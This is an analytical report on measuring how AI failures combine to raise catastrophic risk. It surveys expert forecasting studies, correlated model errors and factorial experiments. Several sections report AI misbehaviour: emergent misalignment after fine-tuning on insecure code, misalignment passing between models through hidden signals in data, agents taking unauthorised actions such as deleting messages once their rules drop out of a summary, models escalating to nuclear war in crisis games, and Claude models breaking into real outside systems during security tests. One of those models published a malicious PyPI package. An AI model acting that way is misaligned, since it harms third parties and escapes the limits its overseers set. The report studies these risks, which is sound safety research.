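Cross-impact analysis has been used for about sixty years, but there is little evidence on whether its forecasts are accurate. It assumes that people judge conditional probabilities better than overall ones, which Gordon calls "unproved". *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques from other safety-critical industries, found theoretical arguments for the method's accuracy but no empirical studies.

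The same review did find a long-run test of the Delphi technique, in which experts revise their forecasts after seeing one another's anonymous answers. Participants in a 30-year exercise on the US mental health profession correctly predicted whether 14 of 18 scenarios would occur. One exercise on a familiar profession is weak evidence about forecasts of AI catastrophes, but cross-impact analysis seems to lack even one such test. Salo and colleagues point out that researchers could compare the ratios stated in old cross-impact studies with what happened.

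The number of questions is also a reason to doubt the answers. Ten events require 90 conditional judgements and 40 events require 1,560, and Gordon suggests that experts may tire before they finish. The method's defenders reply that answering so many questions makes experts notice links they would otherwise miss. This is a good reason to hold the exercise, but it does not make the probabilities accurate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the proper use and limits of expert elicitation for frontier AI as underexplored.

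### Applications to AI futures

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* recommends cross-impact analysis before major decisions such as releasing a model, and advises asking for probabilities rather than scores. It also describes how Kilian and colleagues (2023) used the method to find four clusters of AI futures. In the first, progress is slow and countries turn inwards. In the second, power passes from states to leading AI companies. In the third, many low-capability systems are spread across the economy. In the fourth, progress is fast and centralised, and begins in a non-Western country. The clusters carry different risks, but they are settings in which failures might happen, not combinations of failures.

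No cross-impact matrix of routes to AI catastrophe appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. The most developed recent model of a related kind is in *Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025), which covers global crises in general. It applies cross-impact balances to the state of the world in 2040, using 11 descriptors, including conflict, the economy, food and types of government, with 45 possible states in total. The descriptor closest to AI is information technology, whose rollout may be limited, managed or unmanaged. The team made over 1,800 judgements about how the states affect one another.

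Of the 4.05 million possible scenarios, 11 are consistent. Nine are similar futures of poverty, authoritarianism and violence, which the team groups as "Illiberal Decline". Another is a general collapse, and the last is a large improvement in human wellbeing. When the program adjusts the inconsistent scenarios step by step, over three million end in Illiberal Decline, about half a million in collapse and about ten thousand in the good outcome. The three largest groups within Illiberal Decline all have an unmanaged rollout of information technology, while the collapse has a limited rollout.

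The counts do not support Homer-Dixon and colleagues' claim that the consistent scenarios are the world's most probable futures. They give every starting combination equal weight, however unlikely, so three million out of four million is not a 75% chance. The scores are also hard to interpret. In this model, a larger number means that the team is more confident an influence exists, not that the influence is stronger. Two confident judgements about weak influences can therefore outweigh one tentative judgement about a strong one. A zero may mean that there is no influence, that opposite influences cancel out, or that the team could not tell.

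Some of the results are also fragile. The scenario that attracts the most others, about a million, has a consistency value of zero, so for at least one descriptor another state scores equally well. Lowering a single relevant score by one point could make the scenario inconsistent, although a similar one might take its place. The team plans to publish the matrix with a justification for every score so others can enter their own judgements. An AI version could start from the same design, but would need descriptors for failures such as model theft or loss of control, and a separate estimate of how likely each combination is to end in catastrophe.

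## Expert judgement: conditional forecasts of combined events

In a cross-impact matrix, experts estimate how failures affect one another. For an interaction contrast, they also need to estimate the consequences of the failures happening together.

Seven probabilities are enough to calculate the excess risk from two failures, A and B, and the total risk of catastrophe. Three are the probabilities of A, of B and of both. The other four are the probabilities of catastrophe after neither failure, after A alone, after B alone and after both. A typical survey collects at most five: the probabilities of A, of B and of catastrophe, and one conditional forecast for each failure, such as the probability of catastrophe if A happens. Like an entry in a cross-impact matrix, that forecast averages over futures with and without B, so it doesn't separate the risk after A alone from the risk after both.

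Experts can supply the missing information by also estimating how likely both failures are to happen together and how likely catastrophe is if they do. In the running example with independent failures, A and B each have a probability of 0.10, and catastrophe has a probability of 0.085 given A and 0.085 given B. Futures that contain A and end in catastrophe therefore have a total probability of 0.10 × 0.085 = 0.0085. Suppose an expert adds that both failures happen with probability 0.01 and that catastrophe then has a probability of 0.40. Futures with both failures account for 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.004 of the 0.0085, which leaves 0.0045 for futures with A alone. Since A alone has a probability of 0.09, the probability of catastrophe given A alone is 0.0045 / 0.09 = 0.05. The same steps give the remaining values and a contrast of 0.30.

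### The Conditional Trees study

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Forecasting Research Institute, asked forecasters about whole combinations of AI events. Its main aim was to find good early indicators of AI risk, and the survey of combinations was a late addition.

The team interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk, for about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a world population below 5,000. Then, usually for three successive dates, they named events, each at least 10% likely, that would most raise their estimate. The team turned these ideas into 75 questions with detailed rules for deciding the answers.

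To rank the questions, McCaslin and colleagues used the value of information, which measures how much learning an answer would change a forecast on average. If learning the answer moves a forecast from p to q, the size of the change is

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

The value of information is the average of this quantity over "yes" and "no", weighted by the probability the forecaster gives each answer. McCaslin and colleagues report it as a percentage of the maximum, which is the value of learning whether extinction will happen.

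One superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance that AI systems would stop many people from accessing their money, voting or moving freely, but would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if this happened. The question scored 25% of the maximum for this person. Its average score across the group was 3.6%, the highest of any question for 2030. The sample had only eight superforecasters, so one person's forecasts could decide the ranking.

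A high score does not indicate how two events combine. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that, without information on how two conditions are related, nobody can tell whether their combined value is additive, synergistic or antagonistic.

### The survey of combinations

For the combinations survey, the team chose four events that the superforecasters had rated as informative. The table shows the group's earlier answers about each event separately.

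| Event | Deadline | Average probability | Average factor by which the event multiplied the forecast of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems shut many people out of finances, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 16% | 13 |
| An expert panel judges that extinction-level pathogens are possible and will become cheap to make | 2030 | 39% | 1.9 |
| AI systems unintentionally kill over a million people, and experts judge the global response ineffective | 2050 | 6% | 23 |
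| Developers shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 38% | 2.4 |

Four yes-or-no events have 16 possible combinations, from none of them to all four. The superforecasters who responded, seven of the eight, used a spreadsheet to give the probability of each combination and the chance of extinction if it occurred. The spreadsheet showed the overall chance of extinction that their answers implied. The 16 probabilities had to add up to 100%, which is enough to make the answers coherent, so this format avoids the contradictions common in cross-impact matrices. Most of the responses came in February and March 2024.

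On average, their answers implied a 0.94% chance of extinction. That chance rose to about 10% if all four events happened and fell to about 0.3% if none did. The report also gives a simplified version with two events, the pathogen judgement and the mass deaths. The probability that both happen is 2.82%, and the chance of extinction is then 6.21%. If neither happens, the chance is roughly 0.5%.

The contrast also requires the chance of extinction after the pathogen judgement alone and after the mass deaths alone, which the report gives only in a diagram and data files. Since 6.21% and 0.47% add up to about 6.7%, the contrast is positive if the other two values add up to less than that, and negative if they add up to more.

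The overall average of 0.94% limits the missing values but doesn't determine the sign of the contrast. If the two events have the probabilities in the table, 39% and 6%, the missing values could be about 1.3% after the pathogen judgement alone and 0.5% after the mass deaths alone, for a contrast of about +5 percentage points. They could also be 0.5% and 10%, for a contrast of about −4 points. In the second case, the mass deaths alone raise the forecast so much that the pathogen judgement adds nothing.

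Filling the gap with the earlier survey would be a mistake. In that survey, mass deaths multiplied the forecast of extinction by 23 on average, while in the combinations survey mass deaths and the pathogen judgement together multiplied it by only 6.6. The difference probably comes from how the figures were calculated, rather than from the pathogen judgement making the world much safer. The first figure averages each person's ratio, so one extreme answer can dominate it, while the second divides one group average by another. Two forecasters had also raised their overall estimates between the surveys. One went from 1% to 4.2%, and that new estimate contributes 0.6 percentage points to a plain average of seven people.

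McCaslin and colleagues also averaged the probability of each combination separately from the chance of extinction if it occurs, and multiplying these averages can misstate the average risk. Suppose one forecaster gives a combination a 10% probability and a 1% chance of extinction if it occurs, while another gives it a 1% probability and a 20% chance of extinction. The combination adds 0.1 percentage points to the first forecaster's total risk of extinction and 0.2 to the second's, an average of 0.15. Multiplying the average probability (5.5%) by the average chance of extinction (10.5%) gives 0.58 points, almost four times as much. It is safer to calculate each forecaster's contrast and excess risk first and then summarise across forecasters.

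Even a complete two-event table would not isolate the pair, because each cell averages over the other two events. For example, futures with mass deaths may also contain more power-seeking systems. With all 16 combinations, the analyst can calculate the contrast for one pair while holding the other two events fixed. There are six pairs, each with four settings of the other two events, so each forecaster's answers contain 24 such contrasts.

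The survey's events also differ from joint states because an event in 2029 and another in 2048 count as "both", even if the first stopped mattering long before the second. The mass-deaths event itself combines a disaster with a poor response, so a single forecast for it already includes any interaction between the two.

The respondents to the combinations survey were all sceptics, whose initial estimates of extinction risk averaged 0.25%. The 11 experts who rated individual questions averaged about 17%, but McCaslin and colleagues did not give them the combinations survey because it was so laborious. The results therefore can't show whether people who are more worried about AI also expect stronger interactions. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series based on the study, lets anyone forecast extinction given each of four indicators, but only one at a time. More participants would make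 these single conditional forecasts more reliable, but would not show whether the indicators interact.

### Capability and safeguards in a study of biological risk

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a usable contrast, although it covers only one route, the misuse of biology. The researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters to estimate the probability that humans would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

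The median expert put this risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving problems with laboratory experiments. The median was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, that last figure fell to 0.4% if two safeguards were in place. AI companies would have to keep their leading models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions), and companies that sell synthetic genetic material would have to screen customers and orders.

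If the dangerous capability counts as one failure and the absence of these safeguards as the other, the study supplies three of the four cells.

| | Safeguards in place | Safeguards absent |
|---|---|---|
| AI lacks the capability | not given | about 0.3% |
| AI has the capability | 0.4% | 1.25% |

If x is the missing value in percentage points, the contrast is 1.25 − 0.4 − 0.3 + x, or 0.55 + x, which is positive for any possible x. If the safeguards do not increase risk, x is between 0 and 0.3, so the contrast is between 0.55 and 0.85 percentage points. By these forecasts, the capability is much more dangerous without the safeguards, so the safeguards prevent much more harm once the capability exists.

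This calculation treats the baseline forecast as the risk with neither the capability nor the safeguards. That is only approximately right, because experts may have allowed for some chance of each. However, most of them expected such capabilities only after 2030, so the capability probably had little weight in their forecasts for 2028. The values are also medians, and a contrast calculated from medians may not equal the median of the contrasts calculated for each expert.

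To calculate excess risk from this contrast, an analyst also needs the probability that the capability arrives without the safeguards. If that probability were one in ten, the excess would be between 0.055 and 0.085 percentage points a year, a noticeable addition to a baseline of 0.3%. The 0.4% figure applies to the safeguards as a package, so an analyst cannot infer from it whether each would work alone.

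The experts' record on timing suggests they would have misjudged this probability. Most thought AI would not match the top team on the virology test until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. A forecast can be right about how dangerous a capability would be but predict that it will arrive much later than it does.

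### A test against a laboratory trial

Nobody can yet check the forecasts of an epidemic, but researchers have tested forecasts of an earlier step, whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results of a randomised trial were known. In the trial, Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks, three of which were central to reconstructing a virus. Participants were randomly assigned to a group allowed to use only the internet or a group also allowed to use language models, some of which had their biological safeguards removed.

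| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Share of novices who completed all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest, but even their median forecasts implied that the models would double the success rate, while the trial found no statistically significant difference. Such errors matter for estimating interaction because an interaction contrast is the difference between two effects. If forecasters misjudge the effect of AI with safeguards by several percentage points, and the effect without safeguards by a different amount, the error in the contrast may be larger than the contrast itself.

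The trial used models from summer 2025, so it does not measure how much the far stronger models of late 2026 would help. It also did not test a combination of failures. But it does show that experts have both underestimated and overestimated AI. Experts in the 2025 biorisk study expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a written test, while the respondents here overestimated how much AI would help people with lab work.

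After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their forecast of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their median forecast was 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI, compared with 5% without it. A fivefold improvement in laboratory skill implied only about a twofold increase in risk, which is plausible if a would-be attacker faces other obstacles.

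### What an event reveals and what it causes

In the Conditional Trees report, experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI shut many people out of ordinary life by 2030 than if it did not. Will Aldred questioned this result in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the report. He argued that such a warning shot might reveal that AI is dangerous, but might also reduce the risk by frightening governments into acting, and he did not think it obvious which effect would be larger.

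The research team replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that these experts might not expect this kind of harm to provoke a useful response. In an earlier project, a group of mostly the same worried experts had lowered their risk estimates when they assumed escalating disasters that killed many people or did great damage.

Aldred's question depends on the difference between evidential and causal conditionals. An evidential conditional is the probability of catastrophe after someone learns that an event has occurred. A causal conditional is what the probability would be if something made the event occur and left its other causes unchanged. McCaslin and colleagues did not limit their trees to causal links. The judgement about pathogens is clearly evidential, since a vote by a panel of virologists does not make a pathogen easier to build.

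Evidence alone can create an interaction contrast. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI is inherently hard to control, and that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if it is and zero if it is not. Two incidents each have a 50% chance of occurring if AI is hard to control and a 10% chance if it is not, and neither does any lasting harm.

| Incidents observed | Probability that AI is hard to control | Probability of catastrophe |
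|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3% | 0.7% |
| One | 24% | 4.7% |
| Both | 74% | 14.7% |

The contrast is 14.7 − 4.7 − 4.7 + 0.7, or about 6 percentage points, although neither incident affects the outcome. A forecaster who gave these answers would be right, but a regulator who spent money on preventing the incidents would not make the outcome less likely and would lose two useful warnings.

The evidential answers still give the right total risk, but an analyst needs causal answers to choose between policies. This distinction also matters for the biological safeguards. If legislators would require screening only after a near miss, the existence of the requirement is also evidence about the threat, so the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% may be larger or smaller than the effect of the requirement itself.

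### Small numbers, long surveys and questions that never resolve

Many forecasters put the chance of extinction well below 1%, where rounding can reverse the sign of a contrast. Someone might believe that the chance is 0.04% after neither event, 0.16% after either alone and 0.34% after both, which gives a contrast of +0.06 percentage points. Rounding each answer to the nearest tenth of a percent changes the contrast to −0.1. Asking for the number of catastrophes in 100,000 futures makes rounding less likely. Asking about a less extreme outcome, such as the epidemic with 100,000 deaths, also helps, though two failures may interact differently at that scale.

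Forecasters' answers differ by much more than rounding error. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of outbreak forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed after respondents saw the trial results and one another's forecasts. This closer agreement may reflect shared evidence, but it doesn't make the forecasts accurate.

The length of the questionnaire is a more practical difficulty. Forecasters must estimate each combination's probability and the chance of catastrophe if it occurs, so four events require 32 answers and ten require 2,048. Dividing the combinations among many people would be quicker, but measuring an interaction would then mean subtracting one person's answers from another's. Since one group puts the overall risk near 0.25% and another near 17%, their disagreement would hide any interaction. A better design asks each person about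 all four combinations of one pair of events, which takes eight answers, and gives different pairs to different people. This design still misses dangers that appear only when three or more events coincide.

Most of these forecasts will never be scored. Nobody will be able to reward accurate forecasts of extinction, and a conditional forecast is void if its condition never occurs. The superforecasters estimate a less than 3% chance that the pathogen judgement and the mass deaths will both happen, so a forecast that depends on both would have a more than 97% chance of being void. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether people make accurate conditional forecasts, and that most research on forecasting accuracy covers periods of two years or less.

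They propose returning to the participants once the answers to the 2030 questions are known, to see whether people change their forecasts as they said they would. This would test whether the conditional forecasts described the participants' beliefs, but not whether those beliefs were correct. Testing accuracy requires outcomes that arrive within months. For example, an organisation could ask forecasters to predict the results of a laboratory experiment that varies two conditions independently, such as access to AI and access to an expert tutor. The experiment would measure all four success rates, which could then be used to calculate the error in each forecaster's contrast.

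### A two-by-two questionnaire

The design below applies these lessons to two failures over the next ten years. Failure A is an AI system operating outside its developer's control for at least a week. Failure B is direct fighting between two nuclear-armed states. "Both" means the two overlap for at least a day. "Catastrophe" means at least 100 million deaths that begin within the ten years. Each expert answers every question. The answers below are invented.

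1. Imagine 1,000 possible versions of the next ten years. How many contain neither failure, only A, only B, or both? The answers must add up to 1,000, and futures in which A and B happen at different times go in a separate group.
2. In each group, what is the chance of catastrophe?

| Group | Futures out of 1,000 | Chance of catastrophe | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 860 | 0.1% | 0.086 points |
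| Only A | 40 | 1% | 0.040 points |
| Only B | 80 | 2% | 0.160 points |
| Both, overlapping | 20 | 12% | 0.240 points |
| Both, at different times | 0 | – | – |

This expert puts no futures in the last group, which simplifies the arithmetic. The total risk is 0.526%. The interaction contrast is 12 − 1 − 2 + 0.1 = 9.1 percentage points. The joint state has a probability of 0.02, so the excess risk is about 0.18 percentage points, roughly a third of the total. The answers also imply that A and B are dependent. A occurs in 60 futures and B in 100, so if they were independent, both would occur in six futures instead of 20.

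The final questions separate what the failures cause from what they are only evidence of. Experts consider only the 20 futures with both failures, and estimate what the chance of catastrophe would have been if an outside intervention had removed one or both failures and changed nothing else.

3. What would the chance have been without A? (6%)
4. What would it have been without B? (3%)
5. What would it have been without either? (0.5%)

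The causal contrast in these futures is 12 − 6 − 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 percentage points, much less than 9.1. This expert believes that futures in which a war and a loss of control coincide tend to be dangerous for other reasons too, such as weak governments. Preventing A in those futures would lower the chance of catastrophe from 12% to 6%, not to the 2% that a reader might infer from the first table.

The expert should also give a range for the chance of catastrophe after both failures, since that answer has the least evidence behind it. If the range is 5% to 25% and the other answers stay the same, the evidential contrast runs from 2.1 to 22.1 percentage points, and the excess risk from 0.04 to 0.44 percentage points.

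## Experiments: does one AI failure make another more likely?

An expert filling in a two-by-two questionnaire has to imagine the four combinations of failures, but researchers can create them on a small scale and count the results. They can't produce a catastrophe, so they measure minor outcomes, such as a wrong answer or an unauthorised action in a simulated workplace.

Most experiments test a single link. Researchers cause failure A in some AI systems but not in others and compare how often failure B follows. This comparison can provide evidence of dependence between the failures, but not of interaction. A factorial design can measure interaction because it records the outcome with neither failure, with each failure alone, and with both. But the researchers decide how many runs contain both failures, so the experiment doesn't show how often the two occur together outside the laboratory.

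### Errors that models share

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models from different companies make different mistakes, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. The leaderboard from the company Hugging Face had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions. When two of these models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, which had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions, the figures were 60% and 33%.

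Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even those with different developers and designs. A second developer's model may therefore become a less independent check as models improve.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its language model ranks highest. With 20 firms using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the rankings had been independent, the share would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of this gap may reflect sound judgement, since good recruiters would also agree about weak applicants.

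Models may also fail together because some questions are hard for all of them. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that the amount of "excess" agreement depends on how an analyst expects independent models to behave, and on which models and questions the analyst includes. If two safeguards miss the same attack, the total risk is the same whatever the cause, but the cause affects the remedy. Replacing one model helps only if the shared errors come from the models themselves.

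The beta-factor model requires an estimate of how often one safeguard fails when the other has failed, and agreement on a wrong answer doesn't quite measure that either. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a closer measure. Agents running on the same model had an average error correlation of 0.68, so ten of them were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. If each agent is wrong on 30% of questions, a correlation of 0.68 means that a second agent is wrong on 0.30 + 0.68 × 0.70, or about 78%, of the questions the first gets wrong. Ghanem and Al-Bander's assumption that an auditor's blind spots are 90% shared within a model family is therefore high but not absurd, although forecasting is a different task from auditing.

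Choosing more varied models reduces a group's errors a little. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how much structure their written responses shared, measured by how well the responses compressed together. Pairs with less shared structure tended to share fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, which used exam-style questions. Groups of five models chosen for diversity gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions by majority vote, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable groups. Tieman and Markou leave open whether the result holds for agents that work together, where one model's output becomes another's input and shared biases could compound.

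### From narrow harmful training to broad misalignment

Misusing a model's training can cause misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code on similar tasks more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to eight unrelated questions 20% of the time, for example saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The rate of misaligned answers was close to zero in weaker models and about 50% in the more capable GPT-4.1. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

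The experiment had three control models. One was trained on secure code, another was trained to comply with harmful requests, and a third was trained on the same insecure code, but in conversations where the user had asked for it, for instance for teaching. None became similarly misaligned. The third is the most informative because only the code's apparent purpose differed.

The link between the two routes is causal, because the researchers chose which models received the harmful training. The experiment doesn't measure how often such training happens in practice. Betley and colleagues point out that it could be deliberate, if someone tampers with the training data, or accidental, if a company trains a model on harmful examples to test its own security.

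The size of the effect depends on the test. The 20% rate fell to 6% on a broader set of 48 questions, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). The same paper tests an explanation in one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any harmful training, the model's internal activity contained a pattern associated with a misaligned persona. Removing the pattern throughout training cut the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. This is strong evidence for the explanation in that model, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the cause as contested because rival explanations rest on experiments with different models and data.

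Some findings about the effect have also been fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few examples of good behaviour at first seemed to cure the misalignment almost at once, but this result depended largely on how long the training responses were. Domingues and colleagues tested the effect more carefully, with eight models, 13 harmful datasets and 3,202 test items. For 12 of the datasets, they trained control models on the same prompts with harmless answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so neither the test questions nor fine-tuning in general can explain the effect.

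Their results also show that two models can misbehave at nearly the same overall rate but in very different ways. Earlier work they cite found that training on insecure code tends to produce attempts to gain control and violations of privacy, while training on bad advice tends to produce harmful recommendations. Someone modelling combined risk would need to treat these as different failures, since they could interact differently with a war or a cyberattack.

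Misalignment can also spread from one model to another. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers trained a model on number sequences written by a misaligned one. The new model could become misaligned too, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. One such failure could therefore trigger others, as in a Hawkes process.

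### Language models in simulated crises

If governments rely on language models for advice, an international crisis could make a model's failures more dangerous. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

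GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most under time pressure. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

The simulation also included accidents, representing miscommunication, unauthorised action or technical failure. A nuclear-level choice had a 5–15% chance of becoming an action one to three rungs higher on the ladder. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, always in games with a deadline. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, each time because an accident escalated a choice already near the top.

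This resembles a superadditive combination. An accident of at most three rungs can't turn a cautious move into all-out war, but the deadlines led GPT-5.2 to make moves close enough to all-out war that an accident could start it. However, the rules of the game created much of that interaction. Accidents were also possible in every game, so there was no accident-free group for comparison. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) ran a different crisis game with nine models and varied only the language of the prompts. Neither study varied both the crisis and the model's reliability.

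### Factorial tests of AI agents

*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of all four combinations of two conditions. Five models worked as agents on legitimate tasks in simulated workplaces, such as sorting a mailbox. In half of the runs, the software replaced the agent's record of earlier steps with a summary that left out the rules on what the agent was not allowed to do. In half of the runs with each kind of record, the agent had the means to take an unauthorised action, such as deleting messages, but never needed to do so to finish the task. The table shows how often agents took an unauthorised action in the 300 runs for each combination.

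| | Unauthorised action not possible | Unauthorised action possible |
|---|---|---|
| Rules kept | 0% | 9.3% |
| Rules left out | 0% | 55.0% |

The interaction contrast is 55.0 − 9.3 − 0 + 0, or 45.7 percentage points. In ten further workplaces, where agents were under pressure and an unauthorised action was possible, the violation rate was 62% when the summary left out the rules and zero when the agent could still see them. Agents were also safe when the summary kept the rules. This is good evidence that losing the rules causes the violations.

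It is weaker evidence of interaction. Both zeros in the table are true by definition, since an agent can't take an action that isn't possible. The contrast is therefore just the effect of losing the rules when an unauthorised action is possible. Being able to take such an action also isn't itself a failure, because many useful agents have powers they should use only with permission.

Ying and colleagues also varied the pressure on agents, for example with an urgent deadline, which allows a fairer test. Their published figures imply the following rates when an unauthorised action was possible, with 150 runs in each cell.

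| | Low pressure | High pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Rules kept | 8.7% | 10.0% |
| Rules left out | 49.3% | 60.7% |

Here the contrast is 60.7 − 49.3 − 10.0 + 8.7, or about 10 points. A rough 95% interval runs from −3 to 23 points, so the data are compatible with no interaction. When the rules were missing, pressure raised one model's violation rate by 27 points but lowered another's by 7.

Other factorial tests give mixed results. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) crossed three ways of organising a group of agents with two levels of alignment, and found a statistically significant interaction on one of four measures. *SameFact* (2026) varied two features of a safety test's format instead of two risks. The interaction between these features differed sharply across six models, so an apparent interaction between risks could depend partly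 on the test's format.

None of these experiments combines failures from two separate routes to catastrophe. In the test by Ying and colleagues, pressure, missing rules and the power to act all belong to a single route, loss of control.

### Designing a test of two routes

Researchers could start with Payne's simulation and run every scenario with and without a deadline, and with either a reliable adviser or one that sometimes misreads messages. They would assign the four combinations at random and keep everything else the same, including how often the unreliable adviser makes mistakes.

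The outcome must be possible in every cell, and neither too rare nor too common. Tactical nuclear use would be a poor choice because it happened in 95% of games and so could hardly become more common. All-out war would leave more room for an increase, but it is so rare that the experiment would need many games. Detecting an interaction also generally takes far more runs than detecting a single effect of the same size.

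Runs that share a model or a task aren't fully independent, so counting each one as separate evidence makes the result look more certain than it is. *AgentS4D* (2026), a safety test with 328 cases built from 76 tasks, accounts for this by repeatedly resampling whole tasks instead of individual runs. It also finds that an agent's safety depends on the combination of model and surrounding software, so a test should include several of each.

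With three or more failures, researchers need to test the pairs as well as the full combination. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), a study of code quality, defines its three-way interaction as the result with all three factors minus the baseline and the three separate effects. That figure includes any interactions between pairs, so it could be large even if combining all three factors adds nothing beyond those interactions.

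Researchers should publish the rate in every cell, because "interaction" can refer to several numbers. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) describes a convention that halves the contrast. A regression that codes each factor as −1 or +1 gives a quarter of the contrast. The same 45.7-point contrast could therefore be reported as 22.8 or 11.4 points.

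### From the laboratory to society

Even a contrast measured accurately at one level of risk may not hold at another. Suppose each of two failures multiplies the odds of harm by ten, whether or not the other is present.

| Probability of harm with neither failure | With either one alone | With both | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 71% | 96% | −27 points |
| 5% | 34% | 84% | +20 points |
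| 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | +0.008 points |

The failures have the same effect on the odds in every row, but the contrast changes sign and shrinks by a factor of thousands. Experiments need outcomes common enough to count, and catastrophes are presumably rare, so researchers can't put a laboratory contrast directly into the excess-risk identity.

Results may also not carry over to new models. An experiment that used only weaker models would have missed emergent misalignment almost entirely, and in Ying and colleagues' test, pressure raised the risk for some agents and lowered it for others.

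Societies also respond to failures in ways that a short simulation leaves out. Officials might notice a faulty adviser and stop using it, which would make the combination less dangerous than in the experiment. But in a real crisis they might be too busy to check its advice, or several governments might rely on the same faulty model.

A link between failures found in an experiment is more likely to hold elsewhere if its mechanism is known. If a company's agents rely on summaries that leave out their rules, the company has good reason to expect more violations, even if it can't predict the rate. It can also test the remedy on its own agents before deploying them.

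## Observation: AI incidents in which several things failed at once

A factorial experiment tests all four combinations of two failures, but a real incident shows only the outcome when both are present, so investigators have to infer the outcomes of the other three.

### Reading an incident for interaction

An analyst first lists the contributing failures, then asks for each one whether the harm would have occurred without it. If no harm would have occurred if both failures had been absent, the answers give an interaction contrast for that incident, counting harm as one and no harm as zero.

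| Would the harm have occurred without A? | Would it have occurred without B? | Contrast in this incident |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1 |
| No | Yes | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | −1 |

In the first row, the harm occurred only because A and B both failed. In the second, A caused the harm and B was present but didn't contribute. In the third, either failure alone would have caused the harm.

A score of one in an incident doesn't mean that the contrast is one in general, because people investigate incidents that ended in harm. If two failures together cause harm 1% of the time and neither causes harm alone, every recorded incident will score one, but the contrast in probability is 0.01.

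### Four break-ins during security tests

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents, involving seven test runs, in which the company's Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organisations. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a simulated computer and retrieve hidden information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but it did because of a misconfiguration in tests built by Irregular, a company that assesses the security risks of AI models.

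In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. The other two models lost contact with their intended targets and attacked unrelated systems.

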